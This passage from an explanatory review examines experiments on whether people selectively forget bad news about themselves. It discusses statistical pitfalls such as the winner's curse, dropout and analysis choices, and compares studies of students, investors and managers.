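Suppose the true interaction in Bonn was only 5.35 points, half the published figure. With a standard error of 4.4, an estimate has to exceed 8.6 points to be significant, which would happen in about 23% of such studies. The significant estimates would average about 11 points, which is twice the true effect and close to what Zimmermann reported. Statisticians call this overestimation the *winner's curse*. An effect half as large could easily have produced the Bonn estimate, though this doesn't show that the estimate is inflated.

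In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) estimated how often published results would be significant again in a replication with the same sample size. In experimental economics, the chance is 25% for a result with a p-value of 0.05 and 40% for one with a p-value of 0.01. The Bonn interaction has a p-value of about 0.015, so its chance would be between those two figures, well below the 68% we get by assuming the true effect equals the estimate. These are averages for a whole field, and the Bonn result has other supporting evidence, including the direct memory test. But the memory gap shrank by about two thirds when Prati and Saucet repeated that test in Lyon with a neutral film.

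Effects often shrink like this when studies are repeated. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) retested 274 published findings, mostly with samples large enough to detect the original effect. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 to 0.10, and about half of the papers replicated. If the Bonn interaction shrank by the same proportion, detecting it would take about 2,400 people.

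A study planned around an inflated estimate is likely to miss a real but smaller effect. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) describes a drug that seems to cut the rate of bad outcomes by 35%, so researchers decide that 500 patients will be enough for the next trial. The true reduction is 8%, the trial detects no effect, and people conclude that the first result was wrong. A small pilot doesn't solve this because, as *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (2026) points out, its estimate is too unstable for power calculations. A pilot can still show how much answers vary and whether participants return, but for the effect size in the power calculation, it is better to use the smallest interaction that would matter.

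A failed repeat with the same sample size is also weak evidence against the original result. For an economics experiment with a p-value of 0.05, Vu and Faridani put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A successful repeat lowers this to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%.

### People who do not come back

Only people who return count toward the sample size. Assigning the reminder at random doesn't remove the bias that arises when people who remember bad news stay away. In the worked example, if half of those people don't return, the interaction rises from 6 points to almost 9, even though the reminded and unreminded groups are still comparable.

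Zimmermann lost only two of the 161 people due to return. In the worst plausible case, both had received bad news and would have lowered their belief by 50 points. The average movement a month after bad news would then be 5.4 points instead of 3.8, and the interaction would shrink from 10.7 to 9.1.

That method stops being useful when many people leave. Of the 517 people who completed the first session in Cordes and colleagues' study, 403 completed the third, a loss of 22%. If 22% of a group is missing and the rest moved 8 points on average, the full group's average could be anywhere from −5 to 17 points, assuming nobody would have moved more than 50 points either way. Working out what the missing people would have to be like to change the conclusion is more informative. If 22% of the people with bad news in the worked example had left, and all of them remembered it, the interaction for everyone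 would be about 4 points instead of 6, so forgetting would still be selective.

Cordes and colleagues found no sign that bad news made people more likely to leave the study. But they analysed only people who finished the third session, two weeks after the reminder. Someone reminded of a heavy workload might quit at that point, so including everyone who answered the belief question would be safer.

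Researchers should report dropout for each combination of news and reminder. According to the AEA RCT Registry, dropout was not correlated with treatment in *Feedback-associated experience and motivated memory*, an experiment with 150 people. Equal dropout rates are reassuring, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. Bad news could drive away the people who remember it, while those who leave after good news may just be busy.

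### Choices to fix before seeing the data

Researchers can *preregister* a study by depositing a dated plan before they collect the data. This matters here because reasonable analysts could make different choices and get different answers. The table shows by how many points bad news faded more than good news under several of these choices. The last row is calculated from the published estimates on the assumption that reminded and unreminded people had the same average prior.

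| Study | Definition of good and bad news | Outcome | Interaction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann | Majority of comparisons | Normalised belief change | 10.7 | 4.4 |
| Zimmermann | All three comparisons agree | Normalised belief change | 16.3 | 4.8 |
| Zimmermann | Direction of the Bayesian benchmark | Normalised belief change | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| Zimmermann | Majority of comparisons | Posterior | 8.2 | 4.8 |
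| Cordes and colleagues | Majority of comparisons | Posterior | 11.2 | 4.3 |
| Cordes and colleagues | Majority of comparisons | Posterior minus Bayesian benchmark | 21.5 | 6.4 |
| Cordes and colleagues | Majority of comparisons | Normalised belief change | about 8.8 | about 4.3 |

Good news can be defined by the majority of signals or by the Bayesian benchmark, and the two definitions can classify the same results differently. Suppose a student is 90% sure that she is in the top half of a group of ten, and 80% sure that she ranks first. If she wins only two of three comparisons, she can't be first. Assuming she spreads her remaining probability evenly within each half, her belief that she is in the top half should fall to 78%, so the result is bad news under the benchmark definition even though she won the majority. Under that definition, confident people are more likely to end up in the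 bad-news group, so any change peculiar to them can look like selective forgetting. Under the majority definition, chance determines which people of equal rank get good news, so this definition seems the better choice for the main analysis.

The outcome scale can create a false result even when the news is random. If people forget 40% of all news, as in an earlier example, the normalised belief change shrinks by 10 points after both good and bad news, and the interaction is correctly zero. But posteriors rise by 10 points after bad news and fall by 10 after good news, so an analyst who compares them finds an interaction of 20 points. The 11.2 points that Cordes and colleagues found for posteriors therefore mix selective forgetting with general forgetting. On the normalised scale, their result is only just significant.

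Their larger estimate of 21.5 points needs even more care. The reminder came after people had stated their priors and received their signals, so it could not have changed anyone's Bayesian benchmark. Subtracting the benchmark nearly doubles the estimate only because the reminded and unreminded groups had different benchmarks, apparently by chance. Since people usually update their beliefs less than Bayes' rule requires, subtracting the whole benchmark overcorrects for that difference. Zimmermann instead included the benchmark as a control variable, which estimates the size of the correction from the data.

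Researchers also have to decide how to handle people who don't update or who move the wrong way. Many wrong-way movements are noise, since most of Zimmermann's participants who received no news also changed their answer over the month. Dropping people who move the wrong way can make forgetting look selective when it isn't. Suppose news first moves everyone 25 points in the right direction, 40% of people forget it whether it was good or bad, and those who forget end up 2 points below their prior because of a hard exam. After good news, the people who forgot have moved the wrong way, so the analyst drops them and the average movement stays at 25. After bad news, they have moved the right way, so the analyst keeps them and the average is 16. The analyst finds a 9-point interaction, but keeping everyone would have given averages of 14 and 16.

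Dropping people who didn't change their answer is no better, because many of them forgot the news. The main analysis should exclude people only for reasons recorded before the delay, such as failing to repeat the news on the first day. Cordes and colleagues preregistered their exclusion rules and excluded 36 people for poor English, rushing through the instructions or failing attention checks.

Finally, the plan should name one main interaction. Otherwise, a researcher might find that a reminder adds 8 points after bad news and 6 after good news, each with a standard error of 4, and report that it works only after bad news because only that effect is significant. But the two effects differ by only 2 points, with a standard error of 5.7. Data Colada lists this mistake, along with searching through subgroups until one shows an effect, among the reasons so many small studies seem to find interactions.

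The plan should also specify the delay before testing. Amelio and Zimmermann found no agreement on how long it should be, and the studies they reviewed used anything from a few minutes to ten years. If a researcher tests separate groups after a week, two weeks and a month and reports only the best result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to as much as 14%. The plan should also say when data collection will stop, because checking the result halfway and stopping if it is significant raises the chance of a false positive to about 8%.

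Three definitions of good news, three outcome scales and three exclusion rules allow 27 analyses. The chance that at least one gives a false positive is much higher than 5%, though lower than if the analyses were independent, because they overlap heavily.

### A checklist for a finished study

- Did chance decide who received good news among people of equal ability, and who saw the reminder?
- Is there a belief measured on the day, so that weak updating can't pass for forgetting?
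- Do the researchers report the interaction itself, with its standard error?
- How many standard errors is it from zero? A result near 2 is only suggestive. By Vu and Faridani's estimates for experimental economics, an 80% chance of success in a repeat of the same size requires about 4.
- If the result is null, does the confidence interval exclude effects large enough to matter?
- Does bad news fade more on the normalised scale, and as a share of its first effect?
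- How many people left after hearing their news, and could plausible answers from them reverse the result?
- Is there a public plan, dated before the data, that fixes the definition of good news, the outcome, the exclusions, the delay and the sample size, and did the researchers follow it?

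## What studies of managers, investors, students and others found

A full test of selective forgetting needs random news, a measure of people's beliefs on the day they receive it, a delay, and a reminder for a randomly chosen group. Each study below lacks at least one of these. Most found that people remember good news better than bad, or hold beliefs consistent with that pattern, but the largest experiment with random news found the reverse.

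### Forgetting about tedious work

The procrastination experiment by Cordes and colleagues comes closest to the full test, because it combines random news with a random reminder. The 367 participants had to turn rows of numbers into letters, using a code that changed with every row, and they earned nothing unless they finished. Everyone had 40 rows plus a randomly chosen number between 8 and 80 more. Participants learned only whether each of three other possible workloads was heavier or lighter than their own. Two weeks later, they estimated the chance that they had at most 40 extra rows.

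The table shows their average answers, calculated from the published regression. The Bayesian benchmark assumes the correct prior of 50%.

| Comparisons pointing to a heavy workload | Bayesian benchmark | With a reminder | Without a reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 61% | 55% |
| One | 74% | 55% | 58% |
| Two | 26% | 50% | 51% |
| Three | 2% | 33% | 52% |

The reminder made a large difference only after the worst possible news. In Bonn, too, most of the forgetting happened among people who had lost all three comparisons.

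People were too optimistic mainly for reasons other than forgetting. After the worst news, the reminder lowered the average belief by 19 points but left it 30 points above the benchmark. After two bad comparisons, people said about 50% with or without the reminder, while the benchmark was 26%. On the first day, participants stated a belief before seeing their news but not after, so we can't tell whether they underweighted the news from the start or came to discount it over the two weeks. Cordes and colleagues also measured only beliefs, not what people remembered.

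As a check, participants also did a neutral task. They looked at 400 red and blue dots for eight seconds and estimated the share of one colour, then estimated it again two weeks later. People who didn't see the picture again changed their answers by four to six points more than people who did. Whether the question was about the common colour or the rare one made no clear difference, so people don't seem to forget evidence against an event more easily than evidence for it. But the analysis used only the size of each change, not its direction, so it could have missed a general upward drift.

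The beliefs affected how much work people did. After stating them, participants got an unexpected chance to do up to 40 rows early, and on average they did about 30. Cordes and colleagues estimate that being 10 points more optimistic led people to do 2.3 fewer rows, assuming that the news and the reminder affected work only by changing beliefs. The direct effect of the reminder is less clear. People who got one averaged 30.4 rows and those who didn't averaged 28.9 (p = 0.22), partly because both groups include people with good news, whose beliefs the reminder hardly changed.

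The prospect of tedious work seems to be enough to cause selective forgetting even when nobody's intelligence is in question, so a threat to self-image may not be necessary. The reminder's effect also lasted, as average beliefs had barely changed in any group two weeks later.

### Investors who remember their gains

Gödker, Jiao and Smeets (2024), in *Investor Memory*, studied memory for investment results. In their first experiment, 229 people, mostly business and economics students in Hamburg, chose between a safe bond and a risky stock. The stock was equally likely to be a good one, which gained 60% of the time, or a bad one, which gained 40% of the time. Participants watched 12 results and then, either straight away or a week later, answered a surprise question about how many gains and losses they had seen.

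After a week, people who had chosen the stock remembered, on average, 0.9 too many gains and 0.7 too few losses. People who answered straight away made errors of about 0.3 in the same directions, so about two thirds of the bias arose during the week.

Gödker and colleagues report that participants remembered 23% more gains and 10% fewer losses than occurred. Counts are a safer measure, because percentages can make random errors look like a bias. Suppose one person saw three gains, another saw nine, and both guess six. Each is off by three, but the first guess is 100% too high and the second is only 33% too low.

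A week after seeing the results, participants' belief that the stock was good was 8 points higher than Bayes' rule implies. When they could invest again, 54% stayed with the stock even though the bond was the better choice under Bayes' rule. People with larger memory errors were more optimistic and more likely to make this mistake. The study had no reminder group, so we can't tell how much of the optimism would have disappeared if people had seen the results again.

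People who choose a stock may be more optimistic about it to begin with. The second experiment, with 498 participants, therefore offered two equally risky stocks. It also assigned some people a stock at random, to test whether people forget losses because the losses reflect badly on their choice.

| | Error straight away | Error a week later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose their stock | −0.12 gains | +0.36 gains | +0.48 |
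| Received a stock at random | −0.31 gains | +0.18 gains | +0.49 |

Gödker and colleagues conclude that people show the bias only if they chose the stock themselves, because only that group's error after a week, 0.36, is significantly above zero. But the two groups' errors after a week differ by 0.18, with a standard error of roughly 0.26. The number of remembered gains also rose by the same amount in both groups over the week. People seem to remember investments more favourably as time passes, but these figures don't show that choosing the stock matters.

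Another group could earn 50 dollars or pounds instead of 8 for remembering everything correctly, and on average they showed no bias. Like the result with the €50 prize in Bonn, this doesn't show that they had a motive to forget.

### Managers' rankings and students' grades

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to compare people's memories with records of their actual performance. Huffman, Raymond and Shvets (2022) did this with store managers who regularly learned how they ranked against their colleagues. According to Amelio and Zimmermann, the managers had to recall which fifth of the ranking they had been in about three months earlier and predict where they would be in the next quarter, and they earned money for accuracy. Managers who had done well remembered accurately. Others tended to remember a better rank than they had achieved, and the errors grew as the true rank got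 worse. The managers also stayed overconfident despite repeated feedback.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a manager in the bottom fifth can only err upwards. But if everyone had forgotten equally and guessed, managers in the top fifth would also have made large errors, all downwards, and the best managers made few. A bigger problem is that the news wasn't random. A manager who pays close attention to figures may both run a better store and remember its results better.

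Comparing people with themselves avoids this problem. Roy-Chowdhury (2022) used a survey that asked teenagers about their maths grades in spring, when the grades were about three weeks old, and in autumn, when they were about five months old. On average, students remembered better grades than they had received, and Amelio and Zimmermann report that the bias also appears when each student's answers are compared with each other. Students' confidence depended on the grades they remembered, not on their actual grades. That fits the idea that memory sustains confidence, although confident students may also assume that their grades were good.

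Liu and Wang, in *The Malleability of Motivated Beliefs*, compared recalled exam scores with actual scores for 302 students in the Chinese city of Baoding. The students had taken a mock exam in six subjects and learned their exact scores. About three weeks later, they tried to recall the scores without looking them up. The totals they recalled were 0.1 standard deviations too high on average. 59% of students recalled a total that was too high, 35% recalled one that was too low, and 6% were exactly right. Economists who knew the school system had predicted an error of 0.03 standard deviations.

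Students in the lower half overstated their scores, while those in the upper half made errors in both directions that roughly cancelled out. Liu and Wang see this as a sign of motivation, because poor scores threaten self-image more. But two simpler processes could together produce this pattern. If everyone inflated their score by 0.1 standard deviations, and imperfect memory also pulled recalled scores 0.1 towards the middle, the errors would add up to 0.2 in the lower half and cancel in the upper half.

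Students also overstated their weaker subjects more than their stronger ones. For each point a student scored higher in one subject than in another, they overstated the higher score by 0.29 points less. Only the average error shows a bias towards good news. The difference between subjects is weak evidence of a motive, as Liu and Wang partly acknowledge in a footnote. A student who scored 87 in maths and 73 in English may simply remember getting "around 80" in everything, which makes English 7 points too high and maths 7 points too low.

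Students left out 18% of the scores, which adds some uncertainty. If the average error for single subjects is also about 0.1, the missing answers would have to be about 0.44 standard deviations too low to cancel it. That seems unlikely, since students who can't remember a score have no obvious reason to underestimate it so much.

The same students had to apply to a high school after taking the real entrance exam but before learning their results. An overconfident student could aim too high and be left without a place at a good school. On average, the students' estimates of their entrance scores were accurate, at 0.04 standard deviations too low, which is not significantly different from zero. But the estimates were much closer to the mock exam scores the students remembered than to their actual mock scores.

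Liu and Wang suggest that students sense they are overconfident and compensate by lowering their final estimate by about 0.12 standard deviations. They calculated this correction as what remained after accounting for the remembered scores and the actual exam results, so it could also reflect caution or students marking their own answers harshly. Whatever the cause, biased memories did not lead to biased beliefs on average when a school place depended on those beliefs.

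### False memories of test answers

Chew, Huang and Zhao tested memory for single questions instead of overall results. Participants took a Raven test and, several months later, saw six questions with the correct answers, four from the test and two new. For each question, they said whether they had answered it correctly, had answered it wrongly, had never seen it or didn't remember. According to Amelio and Zimmermann, flattering errors were more common than unflattering ones, and the various flattering errors occurred in 25% to 50% of cases.

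Sensible guessing could produce much of this. Suppose students answered 75 of 100 questions correctly and later forgot 40% of their correct answers and 40% of their mistakes. If they assume they got the forgotten questions right, they will report 40% of their mistakes as correct answers and none of their correct answers as mistakes. Since participants were paid for accurate memories, guessing this way would also earn them the most money.

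The link Chew and colleagues found between false positive memories and present bias is separate evidence for a motive. But Sial and colleagues (2023) found that memory errors among 1,292 gym members were unrelated to how present-biased the members were. As Amelio and Zimmermann describe the study, members remembered going more often than they had, and those who overstated their past visits more also expected too many future ones. The two studies measured different kinds of memory, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the gym study doesn't support the idea that present bias drives false memories in general.

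### Remembering one's own choices

People also have reasons to misremember what they did or wanted. Müller (2022) used a Kenyan survey covering more than ten years to compare how many children people had once wanted with how many they later remembered wanting. On average, people had more children than they had said they wanted ten years earlier, and they tended to overstate how many they had wanted. Paying them for accuracy improved their answers to neutral memory questions but not to this one. Parents may not want to think that some of their children were unplanned, but they may also be inferring how many they once wanted from how many they have now.

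Amelio and Zimmermann review several experiments on selfish and dishonest acts:

- In a game of trust, Li (2013) tested memories immediately, after a week or after 43 days. People who had kept all the money came to see their own behaviour differently as the delay grew. People who had received unkind treatment were also less likely to remember it.
- Carlson and colleagues (2020) had people divide money with a stranger and recall a few minutes later how much they had given. People who had given less than they themselves considered fair remembered giving more than they had. People who had met their own standard did not, and the bias faded when a computer made the choices.
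- Saucet and Villeval (2019) tested memory after eight minutes. People remembered the amounts better after choosing the more generous option, but not when a computer had chosen.
- Galeotti and colleagues (2020) let people cheat in a game of chance and asked three weeks later what they had reported. Cheaters misremembered more than people who had no chance to cheat, but only if they had just been encouraged to give back dishonest earnings.

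Experimenters cannot assign selfishness at random, so generous people may have recalled the amounts better because they have better memories in general. This is less likely because they did not recall the amounts better when a computer chose them.

In the cheating experiment, people who heard that cheats should return the money had a reason to lie about what they remembered. The errors appeared only when people had this reason, so they may reflect lies as much as false memories. This is less of a concern in the Bonn experiment, where participants who remembered a poor result could only lose money by hiding it.

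### The largest experiment found the opposite

In *A (Dynamic) Investigation of Stereotypes, Belief-Updating, and Behavior*, Coffman, Ugalde Araya and Zafar (2021) ran an experiment with 1,816 students at Arizona State University, more than six times the number of people behind Zimmermann's main result. Students took a maths quiz and a verbal quiz. For each quiz, they learned whether they had done better or worse than one person chosen at random from nine, so chance decided which students of equal rank got good news. Some students stated their beliefs straight away, and all did a week later.

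| | Straight away | A week later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good news | +0.34 standard deviations | +0.23 | 68% |
| Bad news | −0.21 standard deviations | −0.17 | 81% |

Good news faded significantly more than bad news (p = 0.002). The difference is larger after adjusting for a control group that received no news, whose members became 0.12 standard deviations more optimistic over the week. If everyone's beliefs drifted upwards by this much, the effect of good news fell from 0.34 to 0.11, while the effect of bad news grew from 0.21 to 0.29. However, the control group may have become more optimistic because it had heard no bad news, in which case the adjustment is too large.

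Students also remembered bad news better. They recalled 88% of their results correctly, but were 9 percentage points less likely to recall good news correctly than bad news. Guessing could account for this gap, because there were only two possible answers. If 20% of students forgot their result and 70% of those guessed that they had done worse, students overall would be right 94% of the time after bad news and 86% after good news. The gap also came mostly from students with one good and one bad result, who may have confused the two subjects. The experiment gives no sign that people forget bad news, but it doesn't show that they prefer to remember it.

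Forgetting doesn't seem to explain why the effects faded, either. Coffman and colleagues found much the same pattern among students who remembered their results correctly. Probably only about one in seven of those students were lucky guessers, assuming that people who forgot guessed at random. In this study, beliefs moved back towards the prior even when people could still report the news, which is a problem for any experiment that infers forgetting from beliefs alone.

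Among women, who made up 60% of the sample, good news faded but bad news did not. Among men, both faded by similar amounts. With more men in the sample, the overall result would have looked less like a reversal of Zimmermann's, but bad news still would not have faded faster than good news.

### Closer repeats of the Bonn experiment

Prati and Saucet repeated the Bonn memory test in Lyon and found a gap in the same direction, but only about a third as large. In *Motivated Beliefs Under Delayed Uncertainty Resolution*, Cordes, Friedrichsen and Schudy (2025) used the same kind of puzzles and gave participants noisy news about their relative performance. Participants knew they would learn their true rank four weeks later. They gave less weight to bad news than to good, and the study found motivated memory among those who saw the task as ego-relevant.

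That restriction makes sense, since people who don't care about a test have no reason to forget a poor result. But it weakens the evidence. If participants rated the task's importance after hearing their news, some may have decided it didn't matter because they had done badly. The people who still cared after bad news would then differ from those who cared after good news, even though the news was assigned at random. Asking about importance before the test would avoid this.

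### What could explain the disagreement

The table compares the main studies. "Measured at once" means that some participants reported their beliefs after the news, or their memory of it, before any long delay.

| What people had to remember or judge | Delay | Random news | Measured at once | Reminder group | Memory question | Bias towards good news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence ranking, Bonn | 1 month | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
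| Investment results | 1 week | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Future workload | 2 weeks | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, in beliefs |
| Maths and verbal quizzes | 1 week | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No, the reverse |
| Mock exam scores | About 3 weeks | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Managers' rankings | 3 months | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Test answers | Several months | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Every study without random news found a bias towards good news, but these findings need caution because differences in ability or sensible guessing can skew results in that direction. The lack of random news can't fully explain why studies disagree, because the quiz and investment experiments both used random news and reached opposite results. The length of the delay doesn't explain the difference either, since both tested people after a week. Nor does low pay for remembering, because Coffman and colleagues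 paid only 25 cents for each correct memory and their students still remembered bad news.

Ego-relevance fits the results only loosely. The 2025 experiment suggests that it matters for intelligence tests, but people also seem to have forgotten bad news about a transcription task that had nothing to do with their abilities. Maths and verbal quizzes should matter to university students at least as much. Forgetting may require a strong wish for one answer, whether or not that answer concerns self-image. The studies didn't measure that wish on a common scale, so this is a guess.

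*Motivated Beliefs and Anticipation of Uncertainty Resolution* suggests another possibility, that people stop protecting a belief when they expect to learn the truth immediately. Expecting an answer in several weeks doesn't seem to have the same effect, because participants in the workload experiment and the 2025 intelligence experiment knew they would eventually learn the truth.

Coffman and colleagues suggest that their students remembered bad news because accurate beliefs were useful. The students knew they would take a second, harder pair of quizzes and had already chosen how they wanted to earn money from them. Someone who forgot a poor maths result could make a costly choice. Zimmermann's experiments support this explanation, since bad news kept its effect when people knew they would have to judge their rank again. Amelio and Zimmermann cite the quiz experiment as evidence that announcing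 a memory test prevents selective recall, but the announcement was about the second round of quizzes, and students were asked about their memory only at the very end.

The Chinese students are a partial exception, because they remembered their mock scores too favourably just when they had to choose a school. But they could look the scores up at any time, so they had less need to remember them.

The severity of the news may also matter. In both the Bonn and workload experiments, the effect came mostly from people who did badly in all three comparisons. Losing to one random person, as in the quiz experiment, is much milder news and easier to attribute to chance. People may have no need to forget news that they can explain away. But neither the Bonn nor the workload experiment was designed to test whether severity matters, and severe news also leaves more room for beliefs to recover.

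A single experiment could test both explanations. Researchers could show students either one comparison or three, and tell only a random half that a second quiz is coming. If forgetting depends on how useful the news is, students who don't know about the second quiz should forget more bad news, however many comparisons they saw. Forgetting should instead be concentrated among students who lost all three comparisons if it depends on severity, whether or not they expect another quiz.
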